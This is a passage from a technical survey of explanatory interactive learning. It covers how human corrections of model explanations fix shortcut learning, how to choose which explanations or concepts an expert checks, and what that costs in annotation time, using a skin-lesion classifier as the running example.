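They also show how far feature feedback can outperform labels. Suppose each case has infinitely many yes/no features and the label copies one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. With labels alone, an adversary can choose cases that make the learner wrong in every round. With feature feedback, the learner can predict "no" and show an earlier case in which every feature is absent, until it makes its first mistake. The teacher then names the feature that determines the label, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

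These results require a teacher who is always consistent. If up to k answers are inconsistent, Bar Oz and colleagues' algorithm makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes, where d is DFFdim. With d = 30, five inconsistent answers raise this bound from 30 mistakes to 185. For some teacher classes, no algorithm can do much better. In learning from labels alone, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows with the square root of k. Inconsistent reasons can therefore lead to more mistakes than inconsistent labels, although the number of extra mistakes depends on the problem. In the original group model, the best known bound grows with m² + mk.

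A clinic can't convert these bounds into hours because they cover only the number of mistakes, and the doctor has to check every prediction to find those mistakes. Under the protocol, the doctor also provides a feature only when the label is wrong, so a classifier that uses the patch and gets the right answer would receive no feedback. CAIPI and the gradient penalty were designed for this case.

### How many corrections it takes

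The number of labels that one corrected explanation can replace depends on which rules the labels fail to rule out. Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny colour images, later reused by Teso and Kersting, in which two rules fit every label. One rule is that the four corner pixels have the same colour, and the other is that the three pixels at the top middle all have different colours. Only a correction can show which rule the network should use. Without corrections, their network always learned the corner rule.

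Masking the corners made the network switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the data. When Ross and colleagues included masked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. This reduced the human work twentyfold without changing the annotators' task.

Corrections can also replace labels when the labels alone would eventually be enough. With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Even if marking an image took 4.5 times as long as labelling it, the highest ratio in Zaidan and colleagues' timings, marking 100 images would take as long as labelling 450. But the mask reveals most of the answer, and it is the same for every image, so a person could state it once. When the mask covered the corners instead, it lowered accuracy until the training set was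 fairly large, possibly because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

Ross and colleagues also tried to do without hand-made masks. They trained a network, had a program mask the features with the largest gradients, trained a second network under that mask, and repeated the process. An expert then only has to compare a few finished models. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but some later networks went back to using the squares. The expert still has to recognise which model is right for good reasons.

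In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad comparison of correction methods, testing six. Their main tests, on images of digits and clothing with decoy squares, used a stored mask for each of the 60,000 training images. When they repeated the tests with random subsets of the masks, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the decoy, while counterexamples needed considerably more. At 11 seconds per scribble, 60,000 masks would take 183 hours to draw, and 50 would take about nine minutes.

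Real projects will rarely do as well. Every training image in these tests had a decoy, so the nine minutes don't include time spent looking for images to mark.

Quick, rough marks were enough for some methods, but not for CAIPI. When the masks covered only the top half of each decoy in the digit images, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for full masks. CAIPI's counterexamples raised it by 6.7 points, compared with 20 for full masks, because half of the decoy was still visible in the altered copies.

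Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered neither the digit nor the decoy. These masks contain no useful information, so they shouldn't change accuracy. But accuracy rose 3.3 points with the gradient penalty and 0.3 with counterexamples, and it fell 22.1 points with a variant of the gradient penalty based on second derivatives. CDEP, developed by Rieger and colleagues, gained 17.8 points from the meaningless masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so most of its gain did not come from the content of the correction. Tests of correction methods should include meaningless masks as a control, because otherwise a gain may be wrongly attributed to people's corrections.

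Marking relevant regions was less reliable than marking irrelevant ones. HINT, a method that rewards a network for attending to the right region, worked on the digits but left accuracy on the clothing at 58.2%, almost the same as without correction. In another test, the researchers trained networks on the decoys for 50 epochs before correcting them. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the second-derivative variant, so correcting a model doesn't always require retraining it from scratch.

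On real skin lesions, none of the six methods raised accuracy above the uncorrected network's 88.4%, even though the test set excluded images with patches. The heat maps did improve, and they revealed another possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about, the dark corners of the photographs.

### Tests from 2026

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compares CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of both on 1,830 photographs, each showing one person labelled male or female. The aim was to make the classifier base its predictions on the person instead of the background. A program supplied the corrections from stored outlines, for five photographs per round.

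The uncorrected network had an accuracy of 74.6%. The best version of CAIPI reached 75.4%, a difference of about two photographs in a test set of 257. The gradient penalty alone scored between 68.4% and 72.4%, and the best combination scored 74.9%.

The explanations improved more clearly. Satriani and colleagues measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the person, on a scale from 0 to 1. With CAIPI and five altered copies per photograph, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. One possible reason for the drop is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If some backgrounds go with one gender in both sets, a network that ignores the background loses information that would help it classify the test photographs.

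They also report fairer errors, with women accounting for 53.8% of the mistakes before correction and 52.0% with that same version of CAIPI. With fewer than 100 mistakes, this is a shift of one or two photographs. The outlines included clothing, so the corrections could not stop the network from relying on it.

Younesian and colleagues tested their normalised penalty under full supervision. XIGL normally selects a limited number of graphs for an expert to correct, but in this test a program supplied the true explanation for every training graph. One dataset had random graphs with coloured nodes, in which a small attached pattern determined the label and an extra purple or cyan node revealed the label during training. The other had handwritten digits converted to graphs, with colours that revealed the digit in training but were random at test time. Guessing would give an accuracy of about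 50% on the first dataset and 10% on the second. The table gives the accuracy of four graph network architectures, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Architecture | Random graphs, labels only | Random graphs, with explanations | Digits, labels only | Digits, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 | 71.2 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| GIN | 52.9 | 74.2 | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
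| GAT | 50.9 | 74.3 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

Seven of the eight averages went up. GraphSAGE's average on the digits fell by 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs. It already had the highest score without explanations, so it may have relied less on the colours.

The gains on the random graphs are large but unstable, with standard deviations of 18 to 21 points. GIN's recovery on the digits is the clearest result, although Younesian and colleagues had turned off early stopping, a routine safeguard against overfitting, to make the effect of the shortcut visible. No network classified more than about a third of the digits correctly, even with a perfect explanation for every training graph, and an expert who corrects only some of the graphs will usually achieve less.

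### Unfaithful explanations

All of these methods except the counterexamples train the model through its explanations. Ross and colleagues say that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. If they don't, training may produce a cleaner heat map while the model keeps using the patch. Younesian and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, and think it applies to built-in explanations as well as post-hoc ones.

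Whether a correction appears to have worked can depend on the explanation method used to check it. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the decoy area on the digits different methods highlighted. After training with the gradient penalty, input gradients highlighted none of it, down from 23.1%, which would have suggested to a person checking the result that the problem was gone. LIME still highlighted 32.1%, down from 59.8%. The method can also affect whether a person notices the problem in the first place. The test accuracy of an uncorrected network showed that it relied on the decoy, but a map from GradCAM, another popular method, showed no sign of the decoy, so someone looking at that map would have found nothing to correct.

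Ross and colleagues reply that input gradients are necessarily faithful because they are derivatives of the model's own output. But they are faithful only for small changes to the input. Suppose a model's score is flat when a patch is almost absent or almost complete, and jumps somewhere in between. The gradient is then near zero on photographs with or without the patch, even though removing the whole patch changes the prediction.

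A stronger reply is that corrections can also change the network's behaviour. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on digits with random decoys from 78.9% to 98.8%, matching a network that had never seen a decoy. The correction must have changed what the network relied on, whatever the heat maps show. The highlighted area also shrank under LIME and GradCAM, which weren't used in training. But accuracy can only provide this evidence when the test data doesn't contain the shortcut. On the skin lesions, where unknown shortcuts may remain in the test images, the maps improved but accuracy didn't, and the maps alone can't establish whether the network's reasoning changed.

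Counterexamples avoid part of the problem because the training signal comes from altered inputs, and the explanation only helps the person find the fault. A misleading explanation can waste her time or make her miss a shortcut, but if she marks the patch correctly, the altered copies provide the same training signal however the explanation was computed.

The same alteration can also test the model after training. A program can remove the marked patches from held-out photographs and measure how much the predictions change. This takes no further expert time once the marks exist, and it doesn't depend on any explanation method.

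## Choosing which explanations to have corrected

A doctor with a fixed number of hours can correct more explanations if she spends less time inspecting ones that are already right. If inspecting an explanation takes 4 seconds and correcting it with a scribble takes another 11, she spends an average of 51 seconds per correction when one explanation in ten is faulty, and about 24 when three in ten are. A query strategy, the rule that decides which cases she sees, can save time by raising the share of faulty explanations among them, p, or by finding corrections that improve the model more.

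### Why uncertainty sampling misses shortcuts

The most popular strategy in active learning is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the model's class probabilities are closest to even. This makes sense for labels, because a label usually adds little when the model already predicts it confidently. But it works badly for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut can make the model confident. Suppose the skin classifier gives a benign lesion with a coloured patch a 2% probability of being suspicious, and a lesion without a patch 45%. The program shows the doctor the second photograph, which has no patch for the explanation to highlight, and gives the first a low priority, although its explanation would reveal the shortcut.

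The classifier is at least right about that photograph, but models also make confident mistakes, and uncertainty sampling misses those for the same reason. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) showed this on 1,041 artificial points, with 100 red ones in 25 small clusters and blue ones everywhere else. The classifier started from five labelled points. After 140 rounds of uncertainty sampling, its queries were concentrated around red clusters it had already found, and it had still missed others.

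The choice of questions also affects what the person thinks of the model. Over 100 questions on these points, the model's F1 score (1 is perfect) averaged 0.34 higher on the questions than on separate test data. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias, because someone who judged the model by the cases she saw would overrate it. On 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, however, uncertainty sampling made the model look worse than it was, as one would expect from a strategy that picks hard cases.

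### Choosing by the explanation

XIGL, the method for correcting graph networks, assumes that every training graph already has a label and that only explanations require expert time. It starts with ten corrected graphs and trains the network. In each round, it selects another batch of graphs, an expert marks the relevant nodes, and the network is retrained with the explanation penalty. Younesian and colleagues compared three strategies for selecting graphs with random choice.

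Maximum classification entropy is a form of uncertainty sampling. It picks the graphs with the highest value of

H_class(G) = −Σₖ p(yₖ | G) log p(yₖ | G)

where p(yₖ | G) is the probability that the network gives to class k.

The other two strategies measure how evenly the explanation is spread over the nodes. They convert each node's input gradient sᵢ into a share qᵢ, then compute the entropy of the shares:

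qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

H_expl(G) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ / log |G|

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of nodes, |G|, makes graphs of different sizes comparable. A value of 1 means that all nodes have equal shares, and a value near 0 means that one node has almost everything. Maximum explanation entropy selects the graphs with the most even explanations, and minimum explanation entropy selects those with the most concentrated ones. Younesian and colleagues reason that a very concentrated explanation may point to a shortcut, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and a shortcut is often simpler than the real cause.

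Take three graphs with four nodes each, where the fourth node of graph A is a shortcut.

| Graph | Class probabilities | Node gradients | Classification entropy | Explanation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

For graph A, the shares are 0.017 for each of the first three nodes and 0.948 for the fourth. Their entropy is 0.262, and dividing it by log 4 = 1.386 gives 0.19. Classification entropy picks graph B, maximum explanation entropy picks C, and minimum explanation entropy picks A, which is the only one that would show the expert the shortcut.

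However, A would get the same score if its fourth node were the real cause, and then the expert would spend time reading a correct explanation. The score also depends on the size and sign of the gradients. If all of A's gradients were ten times smaller, its explanation entropy would be 0.99, although the fourth node would still be the only one that mattered. If the fourth node's gradient were −4 instead of 4, A's score would be 0.81, because the formula gives a node with a large negative gradient almost no share. Anyone using these strategies should check the scale and sign of the gradients first.

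### How the strategies performed

XIGL selected 5 graphs per round for 20 rounds from the random graphs with coloured nodes, and 50 per round for 10 rounds from the handwritten digits. A program supplied the true explanations. Younesian and colleagues gave each random training graph between 1 and 25 shortcut nodes, so that some graphs would be more informative than others. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs, in per cent, on test data without the shortcut.

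| Data and architecture | Random choice | Max. classification entropy | Max. explanation entropy | Min. explanation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, GCN | 58.1 ± 21.1 | 54.7 ± 10.0 | 59.9 ± 20.4 | 64.0 ± 13.9 |
| Random graphs, GIN | 68.8 ± 22.9 | 63.9 ± 12.4 | 66.7 ± 27.1 | 66.9 ± 19.5 |
| Random graphs, GraphSAGE | 59.9 ± 16.7 | 73.2 ± 23.7 | 55.2 ± 7.5 | 56.3 ± 11.9 |
| Random graphs, GAT | 52.7 ± 14.1 | 60.4 ± 22.1 | 53.9 ± 9.8 | 50.1 ± 1.8 |
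| Digits, GCN | 26.5 ± 3.5 | 22.6 ± 6.2 | 28.2 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 0.7 |
| Digits, GIN | 32.7 ± 2.8 | 25.5 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 2.6 | 27.8 ± 2.8 |
| Digits, GraphSAGE | 25.9 ± 2.3 | 22.6 ± 8.5 | 26.4 ± 5.3 | 28.3 ± 3.9 |
| Digits, GAT | 26.9 ± 2.3 | 26.6 ± 1.2 | 29.2 ± 11.6 | 28.6 ± 5.9 |

Results varied widely between runs. For GCN on the random graphs, minimum explanation entropy beat random choice by 5.9 points, but with five runs each, that difference has a standard error of about 11 points. For GIN, random choice did better on both datasets, and Younesian and colleagues leave explaining why to future work.

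Younesian and colleagues describe minimum explanation entropy as the most consistently strong strategy, but it beat random choice in only four of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Averaged over the four architectures, it scored 59.3% on the random graphs (random choice scored 59.9%) and 28.3% on the digits (random choice scored 28.0%). Classification entropy had the best average on the random graphs (63.0%) and the worst on the digits (24.3%), so the argument against uncertainty sampling held on only one of the two datasets. The learning rate and the weight of the explanation penalty were also set separately for each strategy, which may account for some of the differences. A clinic that can run only one round of annotation couldn't tune all four strategies this way and choose the best.

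With larger budgets, the differences between strategies largely disappeared because, according to Younesian and colleagues, a large random sample will probably include most of the informative graphs. Correcting only part of the data can save a lot of work even without a sophisticated way of choosing it. On the digits, GIN reached 32.7% with 510 corrected graphs, 500 of them chosen at random, and 33.4% when every training graph had an explanation.

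### Letting the person choose from a summary

In explanatory guided learning, the person looks for the faults herself, using a summary of the whole model. Popordanoska and colleagues' version works like this:

1. The program fits a classifier to the labelled cases.
2. It fits a decision tree to the classifier's predictions and converts the tree into rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. The person reads the rules, along with the cases that each one covers.
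4. She supplies a case that a rule gets wrong, with the correct label.
5. The program adds the case to the training set and returns to step 1.

One of the rules for a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme, is above 73. A doctor could question that rule without looking at any patient records. A doctor would also immediately notice a rule such as "coloured patch, therefore benign" in the skin classifier. But that rule makes no mistakes on that collection, so the doctor would have to make up a case that it gets wrong.

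The summary approximates the classifier. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that a suitable teacher who sees only summaries can guarantee an error of at most 2ρ, where ρ is the largest error caused by replacing a classifier with its summary. The factor of two arises because the current classifier and the correct one can both differ from their summaries. If ρ is 5%, the guarantee allows an error of up to 10%, no matter how many corrections the teacher makes.

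In the tests, a program stood in for the person and supplied one example per round for 100 rounds. On the artificial red and blue points, guided learning with summaries had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling. On the 15 ordinary datasets, it did better than uncertainty sampling on seven, worse on seven and equally well on one. The researchers then added confident mistakes by flipping the labels of 10 out of 100 clusters in each dataset and giving those cases extra weight. With these mistakes added, guided learning did better on seven datasets, worse on five and equally well on three. Its large advantage on the artificial points is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on other data.

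The method also depends on the person understanding the summary. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, tested this with an earlier prototype that summarised the model as ten clusters, each represented by a typical case. Their simulated user chose cluster i with probability

P(i) = exp(θmᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θmⱼ)

where mᵢ is the number of cases in the cluster that the model gets wrong, and θ represents how well the user understands the summary. At θ = 0, the user chooses at random. At θ = 0.1, she is 2.7 times as likely to choose a cluster with ten mistakes as one with none, and at θ = 1 she almost always chooses the one with ten. The method still did well at θ = 0.1.

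This is a generous model of human error, because the simulated user could choose an unhelpful cluster but always picked a case within it that the model had got wrong. A real doctor has to find such a case and recognise the mistake. The tests also left out reading time. At an assumed ten seconds per rule, reading 20 rules in each of 100 rounds takes 5.6 hours, while labelling 100 cases at ten seconds each takes 17 minutes. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that summaries take more attention, and suggest letting the program choose most of the questions and showing a summary only occasionally.

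### Separate budgets for reading and labelling

The person who reads explanations is not always the one who supplies the labels. A developer might look through a few hundred explanations, find a pattern that looks wrong and ask annotators to label more cases like it. Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, give each activity its own budget. The explanation budget B_E limits how many explanations the developer reads, and the labelling budget B_L limits how many cases the annotators label in each round. The human time for a round is then

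B_E · t_read + B_L · t_label

Nguyen and Ghose expect B_E to be in the hundreds and B_L in the hundreds or thousands, depending on what a label costs.

They looked for pairs of cases with similar explanations but different predictions, because the model may need more examples to tell such cases apart. Their program fills one table with the similarity between each pair of explanations, and another with 1 where the predictions differ and 0 where they match. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up each row of the result. In their example, case 1 has a similarity of 0.7 to case 2 and 0.8 to case 3, and its prediction differs from theirs, while cases 2 and 3 have the same prediction. The row totals are therefore 1.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and case 1 has the most influence on the search for more cases to label.

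The experiment classified short texts by sentiment, starting with 100 labelled texts, 2,900 unlabelled ones and a budget of 200 for each activity. Over four runs, the method scored higher than standard active learning in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The standard strategies were not significantly better than random choice. The formula stood in for the developer, so no person read any explanations. A program can compare all 19,900 pairs of 200 explanations, but a developer will notice only some of the conflicts.

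### Ranking patients and measurements

The earlier paper *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2020) addressed the effort of reading each explanation. It used hospital check-up records containing 34 variables for each of four years. The network's attention weights set how much each variable and each year contributes to a prediction, and people corrected these weights by marking variables as "attend", "not attend" or "I don't know". Each patient has 34 × 4 = 136 values to check, so a strategy that only selects patients still leaves a lot to read.

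Heo and colleagues ranked the patients first and then the variables within each record. For patients, they used either the network's uncertainty or an influence score, which estimates how leaving a patient out of training would change the errors on the worst-predicted validation cases. The two worked about equally well, but uncertainty took much less computation. For variables, the best measure was a counterfactual score, the change in the prediction when the program sets a variable's attention to zero. This score finds the variables that most affect the prediction, so the person only has to judge whether they should affect it.

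On heart failure, 100 annotated examples chosen this way gave about the same AUC (0.64) as 400 chosen at random. The final gains were modest, at 0.661 compared with 0.641 on heart failure and 0.637 compared with 0.628 on cardiovascular disease. Real annotators also answered faster on all five tasks when the program listed the variables by uncertainty instead of in their original order. A ranked list might also influence people's answers, but response times don't measure that.

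Like other forms of uncertainty sampling, the patient ranking can miss cases where the model confidently relies on a shortcut. An influence score could identify them, but only if the validation set includes cases where the shortcut leads to mistakes.

### Information per second

The form of the question also affects how much a person can contribute in a fixed time. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative. The annotator can label one word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a set and label it, or rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end. The paper measures the information in an answer in bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Picking and labelling one of four words has eight possible answers, so it gives at most 3 bits. Ranking four words and marking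 the dividing line has 120 possible answers (24 orders times five places for the line), so it gives at most 6.9 bits.

Richer answers take longer to give, so the researchers choose the question with the highest information rate:

R = expected information about the classifier / expected time to answer

To estimate the times, they recruited people online and excluded those who failed attention checks, which left 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. For a set of n words, selection took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds and ranking about −0.32 + 4.41n seconds. They then simulated the learning process with answers drawn from stored word scores. The total time to reach 75% accuracy is the number of questions multiplied by the time for each.

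| Question | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking four words reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Selection needs more than twice as many questions as ranking, yet takes slightly less time.

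Ranking ten words at a time had the highest information rate, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by this rate cut learning time by more than 57%. However, they only timed sets of two to eight words, so the time for ten is an extrapolation. The best question also depends on the interface. With different assumed response times, selecting from two words had the highest rate.

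The same calculation could apply to explanation corrections. Instead of checking four highlighted regions one by one, a dermatologist could pick the one least relevant to the diagnosis. Whether that saves time would depend on how long she takes to compare regions, which can't be estimated from the times for reading short words.

### When to use which strategy

It makes sense to start with random choice, because fifty random cases give an estimate of p and show what the faults look like, including faults in confident predictions. The estimate also shows how much time a better strategy could save. If half of the photographs have the fault, random choice is good enough, since showing the doctor only faulty explanations would cut the time per correction from 19 seconds to just 15. If one in fifty has it, random choice takes 211 seconds per correction, and a better strategy could save most of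 that time.

When faults are rare, the clinic can test explanation entropy before relying on it. The doctor inspects the 50 cases with the lowest explanation entropy and compares them with the 50 random ones. If she finds 15 faulty explanations in the first group and one in the second, the strategy is worth using, but a difference of three to one could easily be chance. The extra inspection takes a few minutes at 4 seconds per case. She should repeat the comparison after a few rounds of retraining, because once the most obvious shortcut is corrected, the remaining low-entropy explanations may be mostly right.

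Uncertainty sampling is more suitable when labels are also missing and the model's main problem is telling similar cases apart. A clinic that suspects its model has learned a shortcut shouldn't rely on uncertainty sampling alone.

A global summary is worth the reading time when confident mistakes would have serious consequences and the person can understand the rules. Rules based on the seven checklist signs would be readable, unlike rules based on individual pixels. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest showing a summary when further corrections chosen by the program hardly change the model. *DECODE* (2026), a system for checking explanations of a model's features, recommends which explanations to check but lets the user decide when to change strategy. It builds on earlier findings that the best strategy depends on the labelling budget, and that people's own choices can match or beat active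 learning, especially early on.

Whichever strategy a clinic uses, it should include some randomly chosen cases in every round, perhaps one in ten. The doctor can use them to estimate how often explanations are still faulty across the whole collection, which isn't possible with cases chosen because they looked suspicious.

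## Choosing which concepts to check when a prediction is made

A doctor using the skin classifier has one photograph, seven predicted signs and perhaps half a minute. Correcting a wrong sign can change the diagnosis, but she doesn't know in advance which signs are wrong, and checking one that is already right may change nothing. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even one wrong concept out of 112 raised the error by 25% on the CUB bird dataset.

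### Scoring the concepts

Shin and colleagues compared five scores with random choice, which Koh and colleagues had used on the birds. A program computes a score for every concept, and the person checks the concepts in descending order of score. In the formulas below, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present, ŷ is the predicted distribution over labels, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are what ŷ becomes when the program sets concept i to absent or present. H is entropy.

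Concept uncertainty depends only on the concept detector:

sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ)

It puts concepts with a probability near 0.5 first, whether or not they affect the label.

Influence on the label multiplies the concept's value by the gradient of each label output fⱼ:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|

However, if the detector misses the streaks and gives them a probability of 0.02, their score is close to zero even if streaks matter a lot.

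Expected change in the prediction considers both possible answers and weights them by their probability:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

A related score is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label:

sᵢ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) · H(ŷ₀) + ĉᵢ · H(ŷ₁)]

Shin and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concepts first, but their description matches the version above.

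The last score is the detector's actual error, |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|, where cᵢ is the true value. Nobody knows it at prediction time, so it serves only as a benchmark.

The scores differ in how often the program has to run the concept detector g and the label predictor f. Shin and colleagues measured 18.7 milliseconds for one run of g and 0.03 for one run of f on the bird model, which gives these computing times for k = 112 concepts:

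| Score | Runs of g | Runs of f | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or concept uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 18.7 ms |
| Influence on the label | 1 | 3 | 18.8 ms |
| Expected change or expected drop in uncertainty | 1 | 2k + 2 = 226 | 25.5 ms |

According to the dataset's records, a person took about 0.7 seconds per concept. The slowest scores to compute therefore add about 7 milliseconds, a hundredth of the time for one check. Computing time would matter only if f were very large or people's time were worth very little.

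To halve the error on the birds, random choice needed 43 checks and concept uncertainty needed 12, which take about 30 and 8 seconds at 0.7 seconds per check. Expected change did best on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with concepts labelled by experts, but the gains there were smaller. The average error was still about 29% after a program had corrected all 22 concepts. No order of checking can make up for concepts missing from the list. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts in an artificial dataset, the error was still about 13% after every remaining concept had its true value.

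No usable score performed best in every test. Choosing concepts by the expected drop in uncertainty did worse than choosing at random on bird models whose label predictor was trained on predicted concepts. Concept uncertainty did worse than other scores on very noisy artificial data, probably because a poor detector's uncertainty is a weak indicator of where its errors are. A clinic that has validation images with stored concept labels can compare the scores on those images without using more expert time. Later papers often test fewer options. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, compares only random choice and concept uncertainty.

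All of these scores are computed for one concept at a time, which can hide useful combinations. For example, a lesion might have one certain minor sign and two further minor signs with a probability of 0.4 each. The checklist total is 1, and confirming either uncertain sign raises it only to 2, which is still benign. If both are present, the total is 3 and the lesion needs further evaluation. Skirzyński and colleagues account for such combinations with responsiveness, the probability that the prediction changes when a person checks a whole set of concepts. Here it is 0 for each sign alone and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the pair. Responsiveness takes more computing, since m yes-or-no concepts have 2ᵐ possible combinations of answers.

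*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also considers combinations of concepts. It approximates the label predictor with a simpler model that lets a person see how interacting concepts contribute to a prediction, and uses this model to propose a few concepts to check.

### Single concepts, groups and batches

Many concepts come in groups, such as the possible colours of a bird's wing. Shin and colleagues scored each of the 28 CUB groups by the average score of its members. Halving the error then required checking 11 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by concept uncertainty. The influence score no longer beat random choice, perhaps because averaging blurs the differences between concepts.

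Whether checking concepts in groups saves time depends on how long it takes to answer a question about a single concept. Seven groups contain about 28 concepts, whereas 12 were enough when the program chose them individually. At 0.7 seconds per concept, the groups take about 20 seconds and the individual concepts about 8. But the 0.7 seconds comes from dividing the time for a group by the number of concepts in it. If "is the wing black?" takes as long to answer as "what colour is the wing?", an estimated 2.8 seconds, the 12 individual questions take about 34 seconds and the groups are faster.

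A clinic must also decide how to divide checks among patients. With a fixed allowance, every case gets the same number. With a shared budget, the program ranks all the possible checks in a batch and selects the best ones until the budget is used up. If there is time for 200 checks on 100 photographs, a fixed allowance gives each photograph two. If 70 are clear cases that need none, a shared budget leaves six or seven checks for each of the other 30, which covers almost the whole checklist.

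Shin and colleagues' bird experiments found that, for every score, sharing the budget did at least as well as a fixed allowance. The influence score gained little from sharing. The label predictor was a single linear layer, so a concept's gradient was the same for every bird.

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) combines a shared budget with a model that abstains when its prediction is uncertain. For each abstained case, the program estimates how much confirming each concept would increase certainty, measured by the variance of the prediction after confirmation. An expert then checks the concepts with the largest expected gain until the budget runs out. Because the expert checks only cases where the model abstained, mistakes the model makes with confidence go unchecked.

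Sharing checks among cases also requires that the cases can wait. If patients arrive one at a time, the clinic needs a rule for when to stop checking concepts for each one. Skirzyński and colleagues use a rule that doesn't require knowing the right label. They check one concept at a time, recompute the label probability after each answer, and stop when the probability leaves the range in which the model abstains, when no unchecked concept would change the probability, or when the case has reached its limit on checks.

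### Including the price of a question

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the cost of each check into a policy called Cooperative Prediction, or CooP. Its score for concept i is

scoreᵢ = α · uncertaintyᵢ + β · influenceᵢ − γ · costᵢ

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. The program scales all three quantities to between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights α, β and γ that work best on validation data. It selects the concept with the highest score for a person to check, puts the answer into the model and recomputes the scores. It repeats these steps until the next check would exceed the budget.

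Chauhan and colleagues define influence as

influenceᵢ = | E[p(y = k | cᵢ = v)] − p(y = k) |

where k is the label that the model currently predicts and the average E runs over the possible answers v, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This formula has a flaw. It averages the label probabilities before taking the absolute value, so a rise under one answer can cancel a fall under the other. If the label probability depends linearly on the concept, the influence is always zero. Averaging the absolute changes instead avoids the cancellation.

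On bird photographs, knee x-rays and chest x-rays, a fixed order of questions learned from validation data beat random choice, and CooP beat the fixed order. On the birds, choosing by uncertainty alone or by influence alone beat the fixed order, and combining them did better still. A more complex policy, trained by reinforcement learning, did no better than random choice on the chest x-rays. The CooP paper gives inconsistent figures for the method's advantage after five questions. The abstract gives 5–10% over competitive baselines, while the results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order.

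For the chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues asked domain experts how hard each of the 13 concepts was to label, then gave each concept an effort rating of 1, 3 or 10. A non-expert can see a fracture or a support device, while some other findings need a radiologist. CooP reached higher accuracy for the same total effort when its score included these ratings. However, the ratings are based on judgements of difficulty, not on measurements of how long radiologists took.

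### A worked example with three signs

Suppose four of the seven signs on a lesion are settled and three are uncertain. The label predictor computes

score = −2.8 + 0.4 × pigmentation + 3 × veil + 3.5 × vessels

and converts the result into a probability that the lesion is suspicious. A positive score means "suspicious". With the predicted probabilities below, the score is −0.3 and the probability is 0.43, so the label is "benign". The checking times are assumptions.

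| Sign | Probability | Time to check | Uncertainty | Expected absolute change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigmentation | 0.50 | 3 s | 0.69 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.30 | 5 s | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| Irregular vascular structures | 0.40 | 30 s | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The last column follows CooP, except that it measures influence as the average absolute change. It divides the three quantities by assumed maximums of 0.69, 0.4 and 30 seconds and weights them equally. For pigmentation, this gives 1.00 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 1.02. CooP's original formula would give influences of only 0.001, 0.006 and 0.010, even though finding a veil would raise the probability of "suspicious" from 0.43 to 0.86.

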